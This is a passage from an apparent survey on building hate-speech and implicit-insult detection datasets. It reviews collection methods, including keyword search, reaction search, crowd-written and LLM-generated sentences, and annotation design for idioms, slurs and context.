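| Searching for local words | Real insults, including ordinary words with a second sense | Native speakers' time to sort out harmless matches | Insults without a listed word get in only by luck |
| Searching for reactions | Remarks that offended someone, whatever their wording | Nearly all the matches turn out to be unusable | Insults that nobody answered are missing |
| Paying writers | Kinds of insult too rare to find by searching | Wages, and most sentences fail the checks | The sentences have no conversation around them and little local knowledge in them |
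| Using a language model | Large numbers of sentences on chosen subjects | Little money, but people still have to check the labels | The model's own habits of wording |

### Searching posts for local words

For *AfriHate* (2025), Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues collected about 90,000 tweets in 15 African languages, which native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. Twitter's search tool recognised only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. For the others, the team had to search for particular words, hashtags, places and accounts, then identify each tweet's language. Existing software did this badly because people mix languages within a tweet, so the researchers trained their own.

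Some of the search words came from native speakers and from existing lists such as Hatebase. To get more, the researchers asked social media influencers to share an anonymous form where followers could enter hateful or abusive words from their own language. Followers from many backgrounds supplied a broader vocabulary. Native speakers then checked the lists. The Swahili list had 36 words and the Kinyarwanda list had 626.

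In a trial, searching for these words returned mostly harmless Hausa tweets. One of the words, *aboki*, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it returns friendly greetings as well as insults.

For eight of the languages, the researchers therefore added a pre-selection step. Each annotator received a separate batch of tweets and picked out those likely to be hateful or abusive. Three annotators then labelled each selected tweet, and the first annotator's choice counted as a fourth label. Even after this step, 60% of the Hausa tweets were labelled neutral. Pre-selection saves work, but it probably favours obvious abuse, because a first annotator who misses an indirect insult removes it before anyone else sees it.

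Agreement between annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. Kappa averaged 0.73 in the languages with pre-selection and 0.58 in the others. Muhammad and colleagues think pre-selection explains some of the high scores. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, they also credit the native speakers who gathered all the tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse.

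The kappas are hard to compare across languages, though. The researchers used a version that sets chance agreement at one third, because there are three labels, no matter how often annotators use each one. In Twi, 84% of the tweets are abusive, 11% are hateful and 5% are neutral. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 72% of the tweets:

0.84² + 0.11² + 0.05² = 0.72

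This random labelling would have a kappa of (0.72 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.58, on the researchers' measure. If chance agreement is set at 72% instead of 33%, the reported Twi kappa of 0.75 drops to about 0.40. Kinyarwanda's kappa of 0.81 hardly changes, because its labels are spread more evenly.

Searching for hateful words can also leave too few hateful examples. The Yoruba data has 150 hateful tweets. Every test set had at least 100 tweets of each class, so no more than 50 hateful Yoruba tweets were left for training. A classifier trained only on Yoruba had an F1 of 0.07 on hate, while GPT-4o reached 0.53 with 20 labelled examples in its prompt. Training one classifier on all 15 languages helped a little: its average macro-F1 was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for separate classifiers.

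The researchers downloaded their tweets through a free programme for academics. Twitter has since ended it, so repeating the project today would cost more.

### Searching for reactions

Insults that contain no telltale word can often be found through the conversation that follows them. Tsai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Conflicts in Social Media Posts*, searched Twitter's whole history for people who wrote that they "didn't mean to offend". In one of the conversations, a user remarked, "I hear losing weight helps reduce knee pain," which a search for insulting words would have missed. The other person replied, "You don't know one thing about me," and the first user apologised.

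The researchers call the result the Unintended Offense dataset. Their search returned 201,000 posts, but users had deleted or hidden parts of many conversations. The researchers kept only English conversations between two people in which it was clear which remark the apology referred to, and dropped remarks that contained links. This left 4,027 conversations, 2% of the original matches. Crowd workers rated 2,401 of the remarks from 0 to 100, and the 1,306 with an average rating of at least 50 counted as offensive.

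Of the offensive remarks, 74% contain no word from a list of abusive words, compared with 38% of the offensive tweets from Zampieri and colleagues and 22% of those in the Founta dataset. (The list is not the one Yin and Zubiaga used, so these percentages are comparable only with one another.) The remarks' mix of topics is also closer to that of the Founta tweets, which began as a random sample, than the mix in two older datasets that Tsai and colleagues checked. People apologise in conversations about any topic, whereas a search for "gun control" finds only arguments about that topic.

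But people who insult others on purpose seldom apologise, so the search finds tactless remarks but few coined slurs or dog whistles. It also misses every insult that the target ignored or didn't notice. Searching for other replies, such as "What's that supposed to mean?", might find more of the deliberate insults, but the researchers did not try this.

Training on the new dataset seemed to help classifiers a great deal. BERT found 14% of the offensive remarks in the test set after training on the Founta tweets, and 65% after training on other remarks from the new dataset. When the researchers added unlabelled remarks and treated them all as offensive, BERT found 83%.

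These gains are probably inflated, because all the harmless posts in the new training data and the test came from the Founta collection. A classifier could do well just by distinguishing replies in a tense conversation from ordinary tweets. The researchers had about 1,100 replies that annotators had rated as inoffensive, and using those as the harmless posts would have made the test fairer.

Five annotators rated each of 200 remarks twice, first without the conversation and then with it. Seeing the conversation raised the ratings more often than it lowered them. Anyone who collects posts from conversations should therefore store the whole conversation, even if the first classifier will read only the remark.

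### Paying people to write indirect insults

Some insults, such as insulting comparisons, are too rare for either kind of search. Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Euphemistic Abuse*, studied a similarly rare kind, in which someone expresses an open insult in milder words. They paid crowd workers to write examples:

1. The researchers chose 97 openly insulting sentences, such as "You are boring."
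2. Workers rewrote them without any abusive word. Each result had to be a single sentence that was clearly insulting and that readers could understand without context or special knowledge. One was "You inspire me to fall asleep."
3. The researchers removed sentences that broke these rules, as well as near-duplicates.
4. Five other workers, who had not seen the original insult, judged each remaining sentence, and the majority decided. They could also choose "criticism", so that they would not label harsh criticism as abuse.
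5. For harmless examples, the researchers cut insults back to an innocent beginning, such as "You'll let anyone ...", and asked more workers to complete it. One of the results was "You'll let anyone get away with their actions."

In total, 631 workers wrote 10,538 sentences. The final dataset has 1,797, of which 640 are insults, or about one insult for every 16 sentences written. Many of the discarded sentences were near-duplicates, which the researchers removed because a classifier could otherwise score well by memorising a few popular jokes.

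The table shows how well several detectors told the insults from the harmless sentences.

| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on earlier datasets of implicit abuse | 0.57 |
| Perspective | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa trained on the new sentences | 0.65 |
| The same, with text from GPT-3 added to each sentence | 0.71 |
| One human annotator | 0.78 |

For the fourth detector, GPT-3 wrote 100 short continuations of each sentence. It often followed a veiled insult with an open one, which is easier to recognise. The last row shows how closely a single annotator matched the majority, so a detector is unlikely to do much better than 0.78.

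The instructions banned insults that require special knowledge. This excluded any reference that only people from one place would understand, and so most of the material that a detector of local insults needs. Fixed idioms, such as "not the sharpest tool in the box", make up 4.4% of the insults, or about 28 sentences. A team that wanted culturally specific idioms would have to ask local writers for insults that outsiders would miss, with a note explaining each one.

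### Writing about "them" first

Paying people to write contempt for real groups raises an ethical problem. *Oddballs and Misfits* (Wiegand and Ruppenhofer, 2024) avoids it in a study of sentences that portray a group as abnormal. For example, "Asians do not use banks" presents Asians as strange without using a negative word or a common stereotype.

The researchers asked crowd workers to describe people who break social conventions, and to refer to them only as "they". One sentence was "They wash clothing by hand." For each sentence, one of the researchers wrote a counterpart about normal behaviour, changing as little as possible. At first this often meant adding a word, as in "They rarely wash clothing by hand." This made "rarely" a sign of a harmless sentence, so the researchers replaced these counterparts with sentences like "They wash clothing in washing machines."

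Five new workers checked whether each behaviour was normal in Western countries, which left 901 sentences about odd behaviour and 804 about normal behaviour. The researchers then replaced "they" with each of seven groups, including Jews, Muslims and women. Five members of the named group judged whether each sentence was abusive, and the researchers dropped any sentence that at least one of them thought unlikely to appear online. This left between 992 and 1,307 sentences for each group. When odd behaviour was counted as abusive and normal behaviour as harmless, the earlier labels matched the judges' labels in 86% of cases on average.

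The best detector combined two models. GPT-4 first generated a comment on whether the behaviour in a sentence was common in Western society. The researchers attached this comment to the sentence and trained DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on the combined text. All the training sentences were about "them", but the detector could still recognise abuse of named groups. Its macro-F1 was 0.80 on the written sentences, compared with 0.83 for a human annotator and 0.63 for Perspective.

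The classifier also worked on 1,028 sentences from real tweets, with a macro-F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a human. This is good evidence that training on invented sentences can help a classifier with real ones. But the tweets resembled the training data. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer had searched for phrases such as "Jews typically" and kept only sentences that made sense alone, which removed about 70% of what they found.

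The method depends on the writers' idea of what is normal. Washing clothes by hand is odd only where most people have washing machines. The detector did particularly badly on 85 harmless tweets that correctly described a group's customs, such as "Muslims pray at dawn." It got 64% of them right, compared with 89% for a human annotator. A team working in Nigeria or Korea would need to collect new sentences from local writers, because translating the existing ones would carry over Western conventions.

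### Having a language model write the sentences

A language model can write more sentences in a day than a few hundred crowd workers. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to produce 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. The researchers gave the model example sentences about a group, and it generated more of the same kind. About half the statements are toxic, and 98% contain no slur or swear word. The researchers wanted equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements for every group, so that a classifier would not learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse.

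The labels come from the examples given to GPT-3, since nobody could read every statement. People checked a sample and considered 94.5% of the statements labelled toxic to be hateful. Further training on the data improved existing classifiers by 7% to 19% on three human-written collections of implicit hate.

Balancing the groups does not remove every shortcut. The harmless examples shown to GPT-3 came from news articles and blogs, and the toxic ones from Reddit and hate forums, so it may have copied two different styles. The lengths also differ, with harmless statements about women averaging 64 characters and toxic ones 81. A classifier trained on *ToxiGen* had a macro-F1 of only 0.58 on Wiegand and Ruppenhofer's written sentences, although both datasets cover many of the same groups.

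Das, Rahgouy and colleagues (2024), in *Offensive Lang*, used ChatGPT to write 8,270 texts about 38 groups, including vegans, tall people and waitresses. An example is "You're pretty smart for a woman." Three crowd workers labelled each text, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.54, and the majority considered 6,522 texts offensive and 1,748 harmless. The paper's introduction gives these counts as 6,616 and 1,654, but those are the sizes of the training and test sets.

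ChatGPT also labelled the texts, and its labels matched the human ones 73% of the time, a poor result given that calling every text offensive would have matched 79%. The trained classifiers did little better. The best, BERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.53. RoBERTa and two others had 0.44, the same score as flagging every text, so they had probably learned only that most of the texts are offensive.

The sentences are also unusually tidy. Das and colleagues consider their formal tone an advantage over social media data, but a detector for social media has to handle slang and misspellings. The collection is more useful as a source of polite condescension than as a sample of online abuse.

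### How machine slang differs from human slang

Asking a model for slang does not solve this problem, because the slang that models generate differs from the slang people use. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared 58,197 slang uses generated by GPT-4o and Llama 3 with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary, which records slang that people use. The dictionary has a fairly even mixture of new words and old words with new senses, but both models generated far more new words. GPT-4o's new words were also more elaborate, with about 2.4 to 2.6 parts per word against 2.0 in the dictionary.

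The subjects also differed. Human slang was often about sex, money and other people, while GPT-4o's was about energy, laughter and excitement. Wu and Sun suggest that training models to avoid offensive output may have caused this. They studied slang in general, but a dataset of insults with the same tendencies would be seriously flawed, because it would contain too few slurs like "Android", which reuse an existing word.

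Machine-written profanity is repetitive. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) compares human-written and machine-written training data for models that rewrite toxic text politely. The most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times, while a single word appeared 15,413 times in one of the machine-written sets. Every model trained on machine-written text did worse than the one trained on human text, by up to about 30% on the main score.

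Pletenev and colleagues' figures only partly support their view that the narrow vocabulary is to blame. The human data contained 390 different insults. A machine-written set with 386 produced one of the worst models, and the best machine-trained model came from a set with only 310. The choice of source sentences mattered more, since all the worst results came from sets in which language models had rewritten negative reviews to make them toxic, and reviews differ from the comments in the test.

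*ToxiGAN* (2026), however, reports that synthetic toxic text can be as useful as real labelled text when a team has little data, and that in many of its tests the synthetic text was better. Machine-written sentences therefore seem most useful as an addition to a small collection of human-written ones, though they can't supply slang coined after the model's training ended.

### K/DA: giving the model current slang

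Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *K/DA*, addressed that last problem by showing the model recent forum comments. They wanted pairs of Korean sentences with the same meaning, one neutral and one offensive, to train a model that rewrites insults politely. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They collected 185,968 comments from three Korean online communities. After removing duplicates and comments that were very short or very long, they had 92,953.
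2. For each neutral sentence from a separate collection of informal posts, software looked up the forum comments closest in meaning, much as EarShot finds similar posts.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the neutral sentence as an offensive one, using slang from those comments. It did this five times, with 0, 3, 5, 7 and 9 comments, because a few comments may contain no suitable slang and a larger number may include irrelevant ones.
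4. A first filter removed rewrites that changed the meaning, for example by answering the sentence instead of rephrasing it.
5. A second filter removed rewrites that were harmless or openly profane, and kept those with implicit offence or current slang.

About 7,500 pairs remained. In one pair, the neutral sentence says that home shopping is for elderly people, and the offensive version replaces "elderly people" with *teulttak*, a coined slur that mocks the clicking of dentures. A team could update the dataset by collecting new comments and running the procedure again, without retraining the model that generates the sentences.

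The researchers also examined 1,000 offensive comments from Korean forums and found that implicit offence was about as common as explicit offence. Of the implicitly offensive comments, 64% used slang from a particular community or altered profanity, and the rest expressed disregard or mockery in ordinary words. One of their examples of such slang is a comment telling "Kim yeosa" to stay home with the children instead of driving. Their English version calls her "Karen", a name that has no connection to driving.

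The 64% figure includes respelled swear words, and the paper does not report how many, so it does not mean that most implicit offence relies on new words. GPT-4 Turbo sorted the comments, and if it failed to recognise a piece of slang, it could have put the comment in the wrong class or missed the offence.

The same model wrote the sentences, ran both filters and scored the finished dataset, so the scores are not an independent check. On a scale from 1 to 5 for implicit offensiveness, the new sentences averaged 2.62, compared with 2.55 for real comments from KODOLI, an earlier Korean dataset labelled by people. The difference is within the statistical error, so the scores do not show that the generated sentences are more implicit than real comments.

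Jeon and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's judgments with those of 15 people. On 100 pairs for each filter, the people agreed with the model 86% of the time about meaning and 90% about implicit offence. The filters seem reasonably reliable, but the model's offensiveness scores are less so. When the same people rated 50 of the sentences for implicit offensiveness, their average was 4.2, far above the model's average of 2.62 on a larger sample.

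The pairs are better suited to training a rewriting model than a detector. The two sentences in each pair have the same meaning, but only one contains the slang, so a classifier trained on them would encounter *teulttak* only in offensive sentences and learn to flag every use of it. This does little harm when a word has no inoffensive meaning, but it would cause constant false alarms with a slur like "Android", which also has an ordinary meaning.

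### Pairing each insult with a harmless use of the same words

Every insulting sentence in a dataset needs at least one harmless counterpart that uses the same words, is about the same kind of people and comes from the same kind of source. If a dataset has 100 insults with "Android" and 10 harmless uses, a classifier that flags every sentence containing the word labels 91% of them correctly. With 100 of each, it labels only half correctly, so a classifier has to learn more than the presence of the word to do better.

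Wiegand and colleagues tested how much the choice of harmless sentences affects classification scores. They kept the same 640 insults and changed only the harmless sentences, in both training and testing. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 0.65 when workers wrote the harmless sentences by completing the beginnings of insults. It rose to 0.82 when GPT-3 completed the same beginnings, and to 0.96 when the harmless sentences were ordinary tweets from the Founta collection.

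In Wiegand and Ruppenhofer's study, even a program that used only individual words had a macro-F1 of 0.80 when GPT-4 had written the harmless counterparts. Its score fell to 0.67 when a researcher had written them, and to 0.49, no better than guessing, once Wiegand and Ruppenhofer had removed giveaways such as "rarely".

These experiments show that carelessly prepared harmless sentences make a test too easy. They don't prove that training on carefully prepared ones produces a better detector, because neither study trained a classifier on the easy sentences and tested it on the hard ones. A better detector is still reasonable to expect, since training data that contains only one sense of a word has no examples of how it differs from another.

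The table gives some examples. The harmless sentences are invented.

| Insult | Too easy | Better |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't want to talk to an Android person like you." | "My Android needs charging." | "I want to talk to an Android person before I buy a phone." |
| "There goes Kim yeosa," about a stranger who parks badly | "The car park is full." | "There goes Kim yeosa," about a neighbour of that name |
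| "You inspire me to fall asleep." | "Dinner is at seven." | "You inspire me to get up early." |
| A southern Nigerian calling a northerner *aboki* with contempt | A tweet about football | A northerner greeting a friend as *aboki* |

In the second and fourth rows, the words can be identical in both uses, so those examples need a note on the setting.

A search for ordinary words that have a second sense also turns up harmless examples. The *AfriHate* team was disappointed to find Hausa tweets in which *aboki* just means "friend", but a classifier needs to be trained on such examples. *SLAyiNG* collected 197,958 sentences containing queer slang, but most used words such as "mother" and "read" in their everyday senses, and separating the senses was the project's biggest task. A team that discards the everyday uses after sorting them wastes much of that work.

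In *PejorativITy*, Muti et al. (2024) built an Italian dataset on this principle. It contains tweets with words such as *balena* ("whale"), which can describe an animal or insult a woman's body. One classifier predicts which sense the word has in a tweet, and a second uses that prediction when classifying the tweet as misogynistic or not.

Established slurs also need non-derogatory counterparts, although they may have no everyday sense. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) describes a corpus of 40,000 Reddit comments that each contain a slur. Only 51% are derogatory, and the rest include reclaimed uses, neutral mentions and unrelated words with the same spelling. Other sources, based on the annotation form for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, include quotations, replies that oppose abuse, people's memories of being called the word, and discussions of the word itself.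 A newly coined slur like *gaejeossi* will have few reclaimed uses, but news articles that explain it can provide non-derogatory examples.

An indirect insult has no single word to reuse in a harmless sentence, so the writer should keep the beginning and form of the insult and change as little as possible until people who know the culture no longer find it insulting. Before training, the team should also count how often each word appears in insulting and harmless sentences, and replace sentences until no common word predicts the label.

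## Choosing annotators and labelling the examples

Developers usually have several annotators label each sentence and keep the most common label. This corrects an occasional mistake by one person, but it doesn't help with an idiom that most annotators don't know, because they will all make the same mistake.

### How a majority vote erases an idiom

Suppose a share p of the available annotators know that an idiom is an insult and mark it as offensive. Everyone else takes it literally and marks the sentence as harmless. A random group of three will label the sentence offensive if all three know the idiom, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do. There are three ways to choose the person who doesn't know it, each with probability p²(1 − p), so:

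P(majority of three) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If 30% know the idiom, this is 0.270 − 0.054 = 0.216, so the group recognises the insult only 21.6% of the time. In a group of five, at least three have to know it:

P(majority of five) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For 30% this comes to 0.163, which is worse than with three people.

| Annotators who know the idiom | Majority of three recognises it | Majority of five recognises it | At least one of three recognises it |
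|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 27% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

Extra annotators help only if more than half of them know the idiom. A team with a limited budget should therefore find three people who know the local expressions before paying for a fourth and fifth. Fluency is not enough, because a Hausa speaker from northern Nigeria may know *aboki* only as "friend". Recruiters could test applicants on a dozen expressions from the glossary, mixed with harmless ones, and record which regions and online communities each person knows.

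Agreement scores don't show whether annotators understood an idiom. If 30% of potential annotators know it and three are chosen at random, all three will miss it 34% of the time, and their shared mistake will look like perfect agreement. Even a kappa of 0.81, which AfriHate reports for Kinyarwanda, cannot rule this out.

The formula also requires a new random group for every sentence. If the same three people label the whole dataset and two of them don't know an idiom, they will mislabel every sentence that contains it, and a classifier trained on those labels will treat the idiom as harmless. One safeguard is to send a sentence to a reviewer whenever a single annotator marks it as offensive. If each annotator has a 30% chance of recognising an insult, this would raise the share of insults that are flagged from 22% to 66%, though the reviewer would also have to read many false alarms.

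### Ignorance and differences of opinion

Annotators can also understand an expression and still disagree about whether it is offensive. In Bokaei and colleagues' study, annotators missed allusions in the Persian tweets and also disagreed about whether sarcastic or figurative tweets were hateful or merely critical (kappa 0.55). An explanation can settle a dispute about an allusion, but annotators who all understand a sarcastic tweet may still disagree about whether it is hateful.

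*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) adopts an older list of three sources of disagreement: unclear instructions, ambiguous text, and the annotator's own attitudes and experience. It treats disagreements from the third source as potentially valid judgements. Ignorance of an idiom doesn't fit well in that category. In Chinese, saying that a man wears "a green hat" means that his partner is unfaithful, and an annotator who takes the phrase literally has misread the sentence.

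Some disagreement between annotators is just inconsistency. In *COLD*, Palmer, Carr and colleagues had three annotators relabel 100 posts four months after the first round. Two changed their answer on whether a post was offensive for 13% of the posts, and the third did so for 6%. So even two annotators with the same knowledge and opinions would sometimes disagree.

A form can separate ignorance from opinion if annotators answer twice:

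1. The annotator decides whether the post is offensive and writes down what they think it means.
2. The software shows the glossary entry, with both the insulting and the harmless sense.
3. The annotator records whether they already knew the expression.
4. The annotator decides again whether this use is offensive.

| First answer | Second answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Offensive | The annotator did not know the insulting sense |
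| Harmless | Harmless | The annotator understands the expression and does not find this use offensive |
| Offensive | Harmless | The annotator mistook a harmless expression for an insult |
| Offensive | Offensive | The annotator recognised the insult, if the written meaning matches the entry |

The gain could be large. Suppose that 30% of annotators know an idiom, and that 80% of people who understand it find it offensive. On the first answer, only 24% will mark it as offensive, and a majority of three annotators will do so 15% of the time. If everyone reads and accepts the entry, the majority will mark it as offensive 90% of the time. However, annotators may start to treat every glossary entry as a hint that the post is an insult. The posts should therefore include many harmless uses of the same expressions, and the team should keep the first answers for comparison.

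When an expression isn't in the glossary yet, the meanings annotators wrote down are the best clue, because one annotator may describe an insult that the other two missed. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends that annotators discuss implied meanings after labelling, and *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports consulting annotators to find out why they disagreed. A confident speaker can sway such a discussion, which is another reason to keep the original answers.

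### "I do not understand this message"

A simpler form would let people say they don't understand a post. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) gave this option to 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight cultural regions. The participants rated English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Half of the comments were likely to divide opinion, 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% expressed moral sentiments.

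People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of the comments. The figure was 4% in the Indian cultural sphere, 3% in Latin America and the Arab countries, and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). Women chose it more often than men (5% and 3%), and people aged 50 or over chose it slightly more often than younger people.

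Americans and Australians are unlikely to have understood English comments less well than everyone else, so the option to say they didn't understand probably also measures how willing people are to admit confusion. It misses annotators who take an idiom literally, because they believe they have understood. The option is still worth offering, but the team should pass posts marked this way to another annotator. Davani and colleagues left these answers out of the rest of their analysis, as many projects do, but discarding them may lose exactly the posts that need local knowledge.

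### Differences between regions and between people

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, analysed how the same participants rated the comments. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19, apparently on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (0.80 each). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Chinese participants averaged below 0.6, although this may partly reflect who took part, since more than two-thirds were between 30 and 50.

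Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. The differences between regions were only slightly smaller in this group, so better instructions alone will not make annotators from different countries interchangeable.

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Ratings from one annotator per country would therefore be weak evidence of opinion in that country.

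Participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral values, each scored from 1 to 5. Two of these, Care (concern about harming others) and Purity (concern about physical and spiritual contamination), helped explain the regional differences. People rated comments 0.14 higher for each point they scored above their country's average on Care, and 0.05 higher for each point on Purity. The researchers stress that a country's average Care score had no significant effect, but the estimated effect was larger (0.27), and with only 21 countries the study could easily have missed a real one.

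Some comments split the regions. For example, majorities in four regions, including North America, found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in the other four, including Western Europe, did not. Such splits are weak evidence about a region's values, because a regional majority could consist of two people out of three. People in the same region hardly agreed with one another, with scores between 0.09 and 0.14 where 1 is perfect agreement, so three other people from the same region might have reversed the result.

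All the comments were in English, and none came from a search for local idioms. The two studies therefore show how much people's judgements differ, but they give little evidence of how many people in a region know a particular insult.

### What to record for each sentence

A yes-or-no label is enough to train a simple classifier, but a fuller record also lets the team check whether annotators understood the insult. The last column gives example answers.

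| Field | What the annotator records | "There goes Kim yeosa," about a stranger who parks badly |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Yes or no, for this particular use | Yes |
| Words | The shortest passage that carries the insult, or the whole sentence | "Kim yeosa" |
| Target | The person and the group, and whether the writer names or implies them | The driver; women drivers (implied) |
| Knowledge needed | What an outsider would have to know | "Kim yeosa" is a stock character, a housewife who drives badly |
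| Severity | A number from 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Implied meaning | The insult in plain words | "She drives badly, as women do." |

Annotators find it hard to mark exactly which words carry an indirect insult. Bokaei and colleagues kept a character only if at least two of their three annotators had marked it. Their annotators agreed less on the exact characters in implicit hate (kappa 0.44) than in explicit hate (0.64). The marked passages were also longer in implicit hate and often covered a whole clause. Annotators should therefore be free to mark the entire sentence. Passages marked as implicit hate contained names more often (43%) than those marked as explicit hate (13%), because many allusions are to politicians and historical figures, and the name is often what an outsider has to look up.

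Annotators should also label the target separately, since they may agree that a post is hateful but disagree about whom it attacks. In the Persian data, agreement (kappa) was 0.60 on the type of target and 0.58 on whether the writer had only implied the target.

Severity needs its own field on the labelling form because annotators often disagree about it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators chose between hate speech, offensive and normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. They also disagreed on 950 test posts, and for 405 of these (43%) they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. If the form had asked first whether a post was offensive and then how severe it was, the annotators would have agreed on the first answer for all 405.

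The paraphrase may be the most useful annotation field for indirect insults. Two annotators can both mark a post about "Jewish daycare" as offensive, one because they recognise the conspiracy theory and the other because they object to the mention of religion. With only a yes-or-no label, they would appear to agree.

Teams should store every annotator's answers as well as the final label, because a majority vote alone doesn't show whether annotators agreed. In *Analyzing Offensive Language Dataset Insights from Training Dynamics and Human Agreement Level*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025) improved classifiers of implicit hate by choosing training examples partly according to whether people had agreed on them.

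### Slurs that are not used as insults

Posts that contain a slur need a further label for how the writer uses it. *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2020) presents the Slur-Corpus, a set of 39,811 Reddit comments sorted into four categories. Each comment contains one of three slurs, for gay, Black or transgender people. Two annotators labelled each comment, and the researchers settled any disagreement themselves.

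| Category | How the writer uses the slur | Comments | Annotators disagreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | To express contempt for a person or group | 20,531 | 9% |
| Appropriative | As a member of the targeted group, without derogatory force | 553 | 68% |
| Neither | To quote it, discuss it, recall hearing it or object to it | 16,729 | 35% |
| Homonym | In an unrelated sense, such as a car's transmission | 1,998 | 32% |

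Overall kappa was 0.60, but this is a poor guide to agreement on reclaimed (appropriative) uses, which are rare and on which the annotators disagreed more often than not. One cause was that the categories overlap. For example, a comment about reclaiming a slur is a discussion of the word, but some annotators labelled it as a reclaimed use. In a later adaptation of these categories, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) let annotators choose several purposes for one post, such as "counter speech" and "discussion of slur", which should avoid some of the forced choices.

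For a coined slur such as "Android", the homonym category would be by far the largest.

Palmer and colleagues took a different approach in their English dataset, COLD-EN. At first their annotators chose from a list of categories, but agreement was low and the labels confused people. The researchers replaced the list with four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the post offensive?
2. Does it contain a slur?
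3. Does it turn an adjective into a noun for people, as in "the poors"?
4. Does it use distancing, which means wording that sets the speaker's group apart from another, as in "pretty for a Mexican"?

Software then derives one of ten categories from the answers. If a post contains a slur, its category depends only on the first answer. Offensive posts go into "offensive with slur" (620 of the 2,016 posts) and the others into "reclaimed slurs" (392). Simple questions are easier to answer, and a team could add one about idioms. But annotators still disagreed about what counts as a slur (kappa 0.38), partly because they had no list to consult. They agreed more about whether a post was offensive (kappa 0.61).

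The "reclaimed" category is also too broad, because it includes anyone who quotes a slur or objects to it inoffensively. In the Slur-Corpus, 17,282 comments use a slur in its usual sense without being derogatory, and only 553 of them (3%) are appropriative. The share in COLD-EN is probably higher, because the researchers looked for slurs that people often reclaim. A fifth question, about whether the writer is using the word or only mentioning it, would solve most of this problem.

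Annotators also need to judge separately whether a text is derogatory and whether it is offensive. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) defines "derogatory" in relation to the person who produces the text, and notes that members of a group can be derogatory to one another. A gay man can use a slur to express contempt for another gay man, and a reader can take offence at a slur that its writer meant affectionately.

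### How much context to show

Kurrek and colleagues rechecked 100 comments that their annotators had marked as derogatory, using the whole thread and the user's history, and changed 44 of the labels. All the comments came from a forum where transgender people parody prejudice against them, so the rate would be lower in most places, but the result shows that annotators who see only one comment can badly misjudge satire.

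The name of the forum alone can help a classifier. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* trained BERT on the Slur-Corpus with and without the forum's name. With the name, BERT wrongly flagged 40% of the appropriative comments, down from 47%, and still found 88% of the derogatory ones. The overall gain was small, because adding the name corrected 1,364 classifications but made 1,067 others wrong. But a forum's name takes almost no space to store, and annotators could see it too.

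Added context can bring annotators closer together or push them further apart, depending on which group a post is about. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated posts first alone and then between two comments written by GPT-4o. With the comments, they rated posts about Muslims, women and Black people as toxic more often, and posts about the other groups less often. Members and non-members of the targeted group agreed more on posts about Asian and Black people, but less on posts about the other groups. Real conversations may have different effects, since GPT-4o had instructions to write both harmful and harmless contexts.

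It is probably best to copy the two rounds and use real conversations. Annotators label the post alone, then see the earlier messages, the forum and the date, and label it again. A classifier that will receive only the post should train on the first label. Otherwise it could learn from "I hear losing weight helps reduce knee pain" that advice about knees is offensive. The second label is better for testing, because it shows how many insults the classifier cannot find without context.

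Annotators sometimes need to know who wrote a post to label it. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) includes a short post whose writer uses an anti-gay slur in a joke about themselves during Pride month. Some readers might take the slur as derogatory and others as reclaimed. When the writer is unknown, annotators can label such a post twice, once assuming the writer belongs to the group the slur targets and once assuming they don't, as in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*.

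### Whether targeted people should decide

Suvarna and colleagues argue that members of the targeted group should set the standard. They recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, and three members and three non-members rated each post. Members and non-members reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Non-members more often saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, Jews and LGBTQ+ people. But for posts about Asians, non-members more often missed harm that members saw.

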